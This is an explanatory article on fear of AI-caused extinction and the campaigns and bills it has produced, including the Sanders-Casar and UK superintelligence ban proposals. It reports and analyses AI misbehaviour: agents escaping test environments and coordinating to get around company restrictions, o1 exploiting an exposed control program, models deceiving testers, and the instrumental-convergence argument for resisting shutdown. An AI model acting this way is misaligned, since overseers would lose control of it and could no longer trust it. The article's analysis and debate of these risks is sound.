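# Fear of Human Extinction as a Reason to Oppose Advanced AI, and the Politics That Follow

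## What is feared, and how the fear became a political cause

Some people oppose the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because they believe it could kill everyone. They include scientists who laid the foundations of today's AI, employees of the companies that build it, clergy, and public figures on the left and right. Their demands range from slowing development to banning it outright. Their critics think that the danger is remote, that it distracts from harms AI already causes, or that the technology's potential benefits justify the risk. The idea that machines might replace humanity goes back at least to 1863, but the political cause, with its petitions, campaign groups and bills, mostly dates from March 2023.

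### The terms

The fear centres on superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, defines it differently, as a system "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", according to Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. This definition is stricter in that the system must outperform every human, but looser in that it need only do so at most tasks. The difference would matter in a law, because a company's system could meet one definition well before the other.

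Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. Developers train a model by adjusting it over a vast number of examples until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing its aims into it as a list of rules. What it will do in a situation that nobody tested remains partly a guess. People can usually notice and correct mistakes in present systems, but the worry is that they could not do so with a superintelligence.

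An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Disempowerment, the permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future, can be such a ruin even if nobody dies. It could happen without a revolt by machines. *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprints a passage describing how. People let machines make more and more decisions because the machines decide better. Society grows so complex that no human could take the decisions back, and by then switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The passage troubled Joy before he learned that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but still saw some merit in the passage.

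A machine could cause human extinction by setting out to kill people, or people could die as a side effect of something it does for another purpose, much as animals die when farmers clear a forest. Joy quoted a version of the second possibility from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the marsupials of South America. Those animals died out within a few thousand years after a land bridge let in slightly more efficient competitors from the north. Moravec imagined robotic industries competing for matter, energy and space, raising their prices until humans could no longer afford them. He thought taxes and laws might delay this, perhaps for a long time.

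Most people who campaign on extinction today fear that AI would wipe out humanity as a side effect of pursuing other aims, more than they fear deliberate extermination. Their argument requires only a very capable machine whose aims leave no room for human survival, so the common reply that a computer has no reason to hate us does not answer it. The two fears can overlap, since a machine that killed people to stop them from switching it off would be exterminating them on purpose, but from something closer to indifference than to malice.

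### Butler's war and Joy's relinquishment

Samuel Butler, an English writer then farming sheep in New Zealand, made the first well-known call for political action against machines. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared under the name Cellarius in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863. Butler applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. He argued that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, that people kept giving them more power to regulate themselves, and that humans would in time become the inferior race.

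Butler feared disempowerment. Humans would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live more comfortably as a result. He did not expect extermination, because the machines would need people to feed them, repair them and above all build more of them. But this protection would last only "until the reproductive organs of the machines have been developed". That exception has since become a central worry, because an AI system that can design its own successors depends on people much less than a steam engine did.

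Butler called for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine. If readers thought this impossible, he added, their servitude had already begun. The letter is partly a joke (it has a passage on the "fertile union between two steam engines"), and Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* records that Butler later worked it into his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). But the letter's argument about timing is serious. Dependence on machines grows until nobody can reverse it, so anyone who means to act must act early. Nearly every later advocate of a halt has used some form of this argument.

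Joy's article of April 2000 turned the worry into something like a policy. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, one self-copying robot can become many. Joy rejected building defences because a shield strong enough to stop runaway nanomachines might itself attack the living world. That left what he called relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

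Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons on its own initiative, reasoning that they were very hard to invent but very easy to copy. Treaties on biological and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993. He also described the Baruch Plan of 1946, a proposal for international control of atomic energy that never took effect. He acknowledged that relinquishment would be hard to police. Inspectors would have to examine commercial laboratories on an unprecedented scale, intruding on privacy and trade secrets, and scientists would have to be willing to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had first alarmed Joy, replied within months in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000), arguing that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer.

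Joy feared technologies that small groups could develop from knowledge alone, without large facilities. The most capable AI models have instead needed enormous data centres, so later advocates of a ban have had something physical to inspect.

### De Garis and the war he expected

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who spent years trying to build artificial brains, predicted in *What If AI Succeeds* (1989) that which species should dominate the planet would become the main question in world politics. He called for an international conference on it. He named the intelligent machines he had in mind "artilects", short for artificial intellects.

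The scheme is clearest in de Garis's 2008 conference paper, *The Artilect War*, which begins by estimating how fast the brain processes information. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and each connection signals at most about 10 times a second, which gives some 10¹⁶ bits per second. De Garis expected engineers to store one bit on a single atom by about 2020 and to switch it in a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second. A handheld device built this way would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second, or 10²⁴ times the human rate, and one the size of an asteroid would reach 10³⁶ times the human rate. These figures cover only switching speed, which de Garis granted is not enough for intelligence. He relied on neuroscience to supply the rest.

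De Garis thought humanity would divide over whether to build such things. The "Cosmists" would build them. Because human life is short and the universe is vast, they would see creating a higher form of being as humanity's destiny, and this belief would become something like a scientist's religion for them. He also gave them two arguments that are really forecasts: that the robot industry would become the largest in the world and too valuable to stop, and that the defence ministries of China and the United States could not risk letting each other get ahead.

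The "Terrans", from the Latin for earth, would refuse, mainly because an artilect might come to see humans as pests and could easily exterminate them. Nobody could rule this out in advance, because engineers would evolve artilects by trial and selection, and the result would be too complex to predict. The Terrans would also be horrified by the thought of their own children turning into something alien. And they would have a grievance, because Cosmists who gamble on a friendly artilect risk everyone's life along with their own.

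A third group would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. The 2008 paper uses the name "Cyborgs" for them, but "Cyborgists", used in Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI*, is clearer. Some of them would argue that their path could end the quarrel, because if everyone became an artilect, there would be no humans left for artilects to exterminate. De Garis thought the Terrans would see little difference between a heavily modified human and an artilect, and would count the Cyborgists as enemies.

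De Garis expected this dispute to end in war rather than a vote. If the survival of the species is in question, he argued, Terrans can justify killing millions to save billions. They would have to strike first, because no human army could beat the artilects once they exist. The Cosmists would foresee this and arm themselves. De Garis expected political parties to form around the question, then assassinations of company heads and sabotage of factories, then a Terran coup against a world government and a war late in the century. He estimated billions of deaths by extrapolating from the tolls of the Napoleonic wars (1 million), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million).

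The last steps are weak. Three wars are too few to establish a law of history, and the forecast depends on a world government, which shows no sign of forming. More seriously, de Garis left out nearly every response between debate and mass killing. Legislatures can ban a technology, states can bargain over it, and builders who share the fear can agree to stop.

De Garis, who was building this technology himself, described himself as both Cosmist and Terran in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators* (2001). He wrote that the loss of humanity would be a lesser tragedy than never seeing an artilect born, but also that he felt a "terrible burden of responsibility" and wanted people to have the chance to stop the work. He would not have stopped it yet, because he thought that for another 30 years or so brain-like computers would be too useful to suppress. His audiences seem to have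 been just as torn. When he asked them to vote on building artilects, they usually split between 60–40 and 40–60.

Parts of this now look prescient. Commercial and military rivalry, including rivalry between the United States and China, drives development, and people who want to stop cite the rivals who would carry on. The Terran complaint that AI's builders are risking other people's lives is close to the centre of present campaigns. Like de Garis, many people in the AI companies are alarmed by their own work but continue it.

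The camps in the forecast differ from those in the actual dispute. Few of the people who build AI profess anything like Cosmism, although some writers do welcome machine successors. The heads of the leading companies have signed a warning about extinction, so there is disagreement within the companies as well as between them and their opponents. The dispute does not follow party lines either. Cyborgists barely figure in the petitions and bills. The forecast's Terrans plan a purge, whereas the main public appeals of the 2020s have been for pauses, safety rules and laws.

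### From a pause to a prohibition

The first of those appeals to reach a wide public was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published in March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act. During the pause, developers and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to check them. Nearly 32,000 people have signed the letter. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that the organisers did not want to halt all AI research or withdraw products already on sale.

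The letter does not use the word "extinction". It asks whether people should risk losing "control of our civilization" and whether they should build minds that might replace them, alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. The six months passed without a general pause.

Extinction became the explicit subject two months later. The *Statement on AI Risk*, from the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed it. So did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose companies were competing to build the technology, and even Kurzweil. The statement commits nobody to a policy, which helps explain how people with such different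 interests could agree on it. It also made it harder to argue that only outsiders and cranks worried about extinction.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. It would last until most scientists agreed that the work would be safe and the result controllable, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) pointed out the unusual mix of signatories, who also included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; five Nobel laureates; and several religious leaders. The institute has since counted more than 134,000 signatures.

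Signatories describe what they signed differently. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. According to Hardin, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement that developers take adequate safety measures first. Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition would work like a licensing rule if scientists could soon agree on a safe method, but would be permanent if they never agreed. Signatories did not all need to fear extinction, since the institute also listed unemployment, lost liberties and national security among its reasons.

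### The warnings of September 2026

Until 2026 most of the pressure came from outside the companies or from people who had left them. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of their test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026).

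*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Coxon's complaint that the companies' safety work is inadequate given the pressure on it. He did not accuse either company of faking that work. He said researchers see the hazard but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. He also insisted that the fear was not a marketing stunt. The timing of his departure counts in his favour, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested.

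Resignations of this kind had happened before, but the reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment and stayed in his job, was new. Within about an hour and a half, he wrote "Jacob is correct here" in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced. He said that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

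The remark in that post about the missing plan is better evidence than the percentage, because Hubinger directs the work he was describing. The percentage is a personal judgement, and he offered no calculation for it. A colleague, Samuel Marks, similarly said that researchers have "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" but no reliable way to align them. Marks was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026). He also wrote that more senior employees are more worried.

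Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, also wrote that time to avoid the outcome might be running out, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more guarded, writing that he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that at the present pace humanity would be lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. The people who posted were self-selected, so their messages don't show how many of their colleagues agree. But the messages quickly brought the subject to politicians. By 10 September, Senator Bernie Sanders had said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence (Huamani, 2026).

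### Five positions

The dispute that followed has five main positions, some of which overlap. For example, a person can think extinction very unlikely and also suspect that talk of it benefits the industry. In the table, prohibition means a legal ban on developing superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. Pacing means slowing development through tests, waiting periods and government powers, without a general halt.

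| Position | View of extinction | Policy it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitionists | A serious danger that nobody knows how to remove | A ban on superintelligence, in national law and by treaty |
| Advocates of pacing | A serious danger that developers can reduce if they have time | Mandatory tests, outside inspection and waiting periods before stronger models |
| Sceptics | Very unlikely | Ordinary regulation of particular uses, with no limits that rest on extinction |
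| Critics of extinction talk | A story that flatters AI companies and draws attention from present harms | Rules on labour, discrimination, surveillance and corporate power |
| Builders | Unlikely, or a risk that the benefits outweigh | Fast development with few restrictions |

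## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is the fullest statement of the argument for prohibition. Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, and Soares is its president. They argue that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, every human being will die.

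They do not say when this would happen or exactly how. They compare the forecast to predicting that an ice cube will melt in hot water, which anyone can do without being able to predict the path of each molecule. Their claim covers only present methods and present understanding, and both hope that humanity will one day learn to build a superintelligence safely.

### The argument, premise by premise

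The argument has five premises:

1. People can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. Training does not give developers control over what a system ends up aiming at.
3. Almost any aim gives a system a reason to gain resources and resist correction.
4. People would die, either as a side effect of what the system did or because it treated them as potential rivals.
5. Nobody could correct the first failure.

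People who believe superintelligence can be built point to the physical limits of the human brain. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, whereas a transistor can switch billions of times. An expert takes decades to train and cannot be copied, while a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its hardware allows. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason to think that evolution stopped at the highest intelligence physics allows.

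They gave no date in 2025, but events since then have made an early one more plausible. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its Astra model. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals human reasoning (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). AI systems also now help to build their successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI's own contribution to research. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks (Schlangen, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also sees evidence of acceleration,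 but it told the prime minister that how far the process would go was "highly uncertain" (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026).

The premise about training follows from how companies make these systems. Developers adjust a model until its behaviour looks right, and they get whatever internal mechanisms happen to produce that behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the problem with the human taste for sweetness. Natural selection favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, and a liking for sugar helped people who lived on fruit and game. But the liking was for the taste, not for calories or descendants. When people learned enough chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. Someone who had watched only early humans could hardly have predicted this. Similarly, a model that learns to help its users might end up pursuing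 something that only accompanied helpfulness during training, and the difference would show only once the model had options it had never had before.

Greater intelligence would not make an AI want what its makers intended. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a species of intelligent birds who feel about the number of stones in a nest roughly as people feel about right and wrong. These birds could learn everything about human morality without coming to care about it. Likewise, a superintelligence could understand perfectly what its makers meant and have no reason to do it.

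The modest form of this premise has good support. As Hubinger and Marks said in September 2026, nobody yet has a reliable method. That month Narayan (2026), Britain's minister for AI, told Parliament about the summer's incidents in *Artificial intelligence update*. In each one, an AI agent left alone with a task for hours or days did things that the people who assigned it had not anticipated. But none of this establishes that a very capable system's aims will end up far from what its makers wanted. Evolution is also an imperfect comparison, because developers can to some extent inspect their products and correct them halfway, which evolution could not do.

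Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any aim leads to the same dangerous behaviour, because some intermediate steps help with nearly every aim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in 2012 for an argument that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had set out in 2008. A system that seeks to prove theorems, cure a disease or make paperclips will do better if it has more computers, money and energy, and if nobody switches it off or rewrites its aims. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot told to fetch coffee cannot do so if it is switched off. It therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no survival instinct or dislike of people.

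When Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI "wants" something, they are describing its behaviour. A chess program "wants" to keep its queen in the sense that it keeps finding moves that protect the queen. They expect training to produce this kind of persistence, because developers reward systems for finishing hard tasks. One of their examples is a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model. Testers asked the model to break into a server and retrieve hidden text, but the server had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a control program that the testers had left exposed by mistake, and used it to start the server with an instruction to print the text. OpenAI wrote in its own report on the model that this showed elements of instrumental convergence.

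The o1 model was still doing the task people had given it, so the example shows a system gathering the means to complete that task rather than rebelling. Sanders and his allies cite a more alarming case. His office's September 2026 press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, reports that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents found their own way onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. They sent one another tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The quoted messages, such as "We should obey collective", are unnerving, but politicians chose them to support a bill, and such fragments reveal little about what goals the agents were pursuing.

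Instrumental convergence also requires an open-ended aim, one that more resources could always satisfy further. A system whose only aim was to sort one list would have no use for a second data centre. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a trained AI would probably have many tangled preferences, and that one open-ended preference would be enough. Many sceptics reject this step.

A system that wanted ever more resources, and was powerful enough to take them, would endanger people even if it bore them no ill will. A superintelligence would not need the farmland, breathable air and narrow range of temperatures that humans need. Yudkowsky and Soares describe factories and power stations multiplying until their waste heat makes the Earth too hot to live on. The system might also kill people because they could interfere with it, especially by building a second superintelligence with different aims.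 Yudkowsky and Soares do not think it would keep people alive to do repairs, as Butler's machines would have done.

The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes from its company and spreads a virus that causes cancer. Humanity then depends on AI for treatments, while machines take over the work that people did. The book offers this story as an illustration, not a forecast. It argues that people can be sure of losing to a superintelligence without knowing how, just as a person playing the best chess program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will do it. The comparison makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. A chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas a new AI starts without factories or soldiers and would have to obtain them through people, or through machines that people control.

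The argument assumes that nobody could correct the first failure, because an AI able to kill everyone could also prevent repairs. Developers would therefore have to perfect their methods on systems too weak to be dangerous, then rely on those methods for a dangerous one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can never touch again. In 1982, for example, controllers sent a faulty command to Viking 1, which had been working on Mars for six years. Its antenna turned away from Earth and they never heard from it again. Viking's engineers had designed the lander part by part, and it was not trying to deceive them, whereas a capable AI that recognised a test would have a reason to behave well until the test was over.

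Many people who accept the other premises reject this one because they think that if dangerous abilities arrive gradually, smaller failures will come first and developers can learn from them. The incidents of summer 2026 fit both views. The companies found and disclosed them, which is how correction is supposed to work, but OpenAI found its runaway agents late.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

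The book's title is a conditional, so it could be true even if no one can build superintelligence soon. The premise that someone can build it soon is what makes a ban urgent, because a ban would be premature if the technology were centuries away. The other four premises must all hold, although either of the two ways for people to die would be enough. The argument also assumes that the system would win any conflict and that nothing else, such as other AI systems on the human side, would stop it.

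An argument with several premises, like this one, can seem stronger than it is to someone who considers each premise separately. Suppose a reader gives each of the four premises a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more confident because they think each premise is close to certain. They also see many ways for a superintelligence project to go wrong and very few for it to succeed.

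Many supporters of a ban would consider 24% more than enough. They need to show only that the chance of death is substantial and that nobody knows how to remove it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes two AI company employees who endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill but described the risk differently. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, made the weaker claim that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and said that people should not be playing such games.

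This weaker version shifts the burden of proof to developers, just as a company that wants to open a nuclear power station has to show that it is safe. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement also does this, since it would keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that the work is safe.

The weaker version, which treats death only as a possibility, is easier to defend but does not by itself justify a ban. The risk has to be weighed against the benefits of superintelligence and the chance that slower, more careful development would reduce the danger. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show that the remaining risk is too high to accept and that no milder measure would reduce it enough.

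### How the beliefs shape the demands

If superintelligence endangers everyone no matter who builds it, a ban must be worldwide, because a country that bans it at home is still exposed to companies abroad. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty with international monitoring of the chips used to train AI. Sanders has compared the task to nuclear arms control. He told Cappelletti that even Ronald Reagan, an "arch-conservative", understood that he had to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev.

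If there is no second try, the ban must also come before anyone can prove the danger, because only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive proof. Schlangen objects that the Sanders–Casar bill seems to outlaw systems for their potential, whether or not they have harmed anyone. Prohibitionists would accept that description. Laws against private stocks of nerve gas also ban something for the harm it could do, although everyone agrees about what nerve gas does.

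If safety research cannot keep up with capability, testing a model before release is not enough. A test can reveal a dangerous ability, but a model may pass because it recognises the test. A superintelligence might also escape from a laboratory before its makers decide whether to sell it, so prohibitionists want the law to cover development as well as sales. After working on technical alignment research for most of two decades, MIRI concluded that the research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and in 2024 it made arguing for a halt its priority.

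### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sen. Bernie Sanders first tried to restrict AI through its data centres, proposing in March 2026 to halt construction of new ones until Congress passed a law on AI safety. The bill's text, published by his office as *AI Data Center Moratorium*, quotes both the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call for prohibition.

On 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. They introduced the bill on 23 September. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

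The Sanders bill would outlaw any system that meets either of its two definitions of superintelligence. The first, according to The Next Web's *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (2026), covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The second covers any system that could plan humanity's destruction or disempowerment and carry out the plan. The ban would be permanent, unlike the one the Future of Life Institute proposed.

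The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six. Schlangen quotes the first, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and mentions hacking as another. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed any of these traits, even if a company used it only internally.

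Separately, the bill would pause work on advanced AI, defined as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more computing operations. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at roughly twice that, so the pause would cover the main models of every frontier developer. It would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The president could therefore shorten the pause by quickly appointing officials who would write lax rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty.

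The department would be part of the cabinet, and a board of experts would advise it. Companies would need a charter from it to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. Officials would monitor the most capable systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and, if necessary, the destruction of a superintelligence. The department would also work with the State Department towards international agreements. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar mention export controls as another way to prevent development abroad.

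Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to Schlangen, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

The sponsors present this as holding companies to their own promises. In their September press release, they note that Meta and OpenAI had each promised to stop development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and that Anthropic had made a similar commitment in 2023. They accuse all three of failing to take meaningful steps to keep these commitments.

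The rule on precursors may cover more than its sponsors intend. When introducing the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", and Schlangen concludes that the bill would outlaw AI that frontier developers already have. If that reading is right, the permanent ban would cover the leading models from the start, and the temporary pause would add little. Casar seems to intend something narrower, since he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. But the text Schlangen quotes better supports the broader reading. The trait of deceiving humans raises the same problem, because researchers have repeatedly caught existing models deceiving people in tests.

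The bill has almost no chance of becoming law in its present form. Republicans control Congress, which has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump opposes limits. He told the United Nations General Assembly that month that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Some who fear superintelligence also had reservations about the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

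This bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In an interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a smaller successor, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI, and suggested that Republicans might support it. The September bill uses that term once and never defines it, as Schlangen points out, so the smaller bill would need new language on its main subject.

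### Sobel's bill and the British government

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026, the day Coxon resigned. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, the campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and bills of this type very rarely become law.

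ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage British security because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. The draft doesn't compare machines with human minds. The wording before Parliament may differ, because MPs often introduce such bills by title and publish the full text later.

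Anyone who developed such a system intentionally, or with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so, could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Courts would confiscate the model, its code and its training data, and would normally order them destroyed.

The draft also controls three kinds of precursor. First, large providers of computing power would have to keep a register of their users. Second, developers would have to take precautions, such as filtering training data, against improving four skills that officials would treat as signs of approaching superintelligence: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing weapons or other high-risk technology. Third, the draft makes it a crime, again with a maximum sentence of life, to pursue automated AI research, in which AI systems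 do much of the work of building better AI without human approval at each stage.

Some of this follows from the belief that safety research cannot keep up. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its work was meant to bring benefits, or that it had followed a voluntary safety code. In cases of recklessness, judges would give credit for precautions that helped to prevent a superintelligence, but not for those designed to manage one. Deliberately improving a model's hacking skill would also count as facilitating superintelligence, apparently even if the aim was to help defenders find flaws.

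Inspectors could test a company's systems without letting it watch, and ministers could order the company to stop a dangerous activity for up to six months at a time, even if it had broken no rule. But the offences would apply only to work done or directed in the United Kingdom. The draft would therefore require the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene a ministerial meeting on the subject twice a year. Officials would also have to write plans in case someone builds a superintelligence anyway, and rehearse them every six months.

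On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026), in *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban*, reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. John McDonnell of the Labour left signed alongside the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. Sobel cites a larger coalition of more than 125 parliamentarians, but its members support "binding regulations on the most powerful AI", which is less than a ban.

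The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Goldsmith, a member of the House of Lords, also submitted a formal question on the day of the letter, asking what talks ministers were holding about international regulation of superintelligence. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records the answer of 28 September, in which the government acknowledged "serious risks" and described Britain's work with other countries on testing and measurement, but did not mention a treaty. It said existing UK regulators would continue to oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". This is a central point of disagreement, because regulating AI where people use it makes sense if the harm occurs there, but prohibitionists fear a harm that could occur before a system has any users.

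The bill's second reading, normally the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on 13 November. On 19 November, MPs were to debate the regulation of advanced AI in the Commons chamber for the first time, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had earlier given the date as 26 October. Lake, an MP for the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, planned to ask for limits on "runaway machine intelligence", binding rules for the most powerful systems and for Britain to lead international cooperation. Backbench debates like this let MPs press ministers but do not change the law.

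By 30 November, Burnham's tone had changed more than his policy. Answering MPs' questions that day, he read out a letter from the AI Security Institute about AI's growing role in building AI and called the day "the start of a new conversation about AI", but he did not adopt Sobel's ban.

Canadian lawmakers began a campaign for an international treaty on superintelligence in June 2026. A treaty is the natural demand in a country like Canada because most frontier developers are based elsewhere, so a domestic ban would barely affect them. Britain's position is a little different because Google DeepMind is headquartered in London.

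### What each definition would catch

| Text | A system counts as superintelligence if it | What this would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement | can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Only systems clearly better than the best experts in nearly every field |
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to; or could disempower humanity | Possibly models already on sale |
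| Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September | exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks; or could destroy or disempower humanity | Probably later systems, but the precursor rule reaches present ones |
| ControlAI's draft | can seriously damage British security by overcoming the state's main institutions | Any sufficiently dangerous system, even one with narrow abilities |

The American wording became narrower between 3 and 23 September. A system that equals human reasoning would seem to meet the summary's test of "match or exceed", and Brockman said the day the summary came out that Astra might be such a system. The introduced bill requires a system to do better than humans, but does not specify which humans. Current models already beat the average adult at many mental tasks, while beating the best specialist in every field is much harder. The Future of Life Institute avoids this ambiguity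 by writing "all humans". Its 2025 statement also sets a higher bar than the wording Hardin reported, because it requires a system to outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, not just most.

ControlAI's definition is closer to what prohibitionists fear, because it concerns whether people could still stop the system. It would cover a program that excelled only at hacking, if it could seriously damage national security by getting past the intelligence services. It might not cover a brilliant scientific system that posed no threat to the state, although Yudkowsky and Soares would doubt that such a system could exist.

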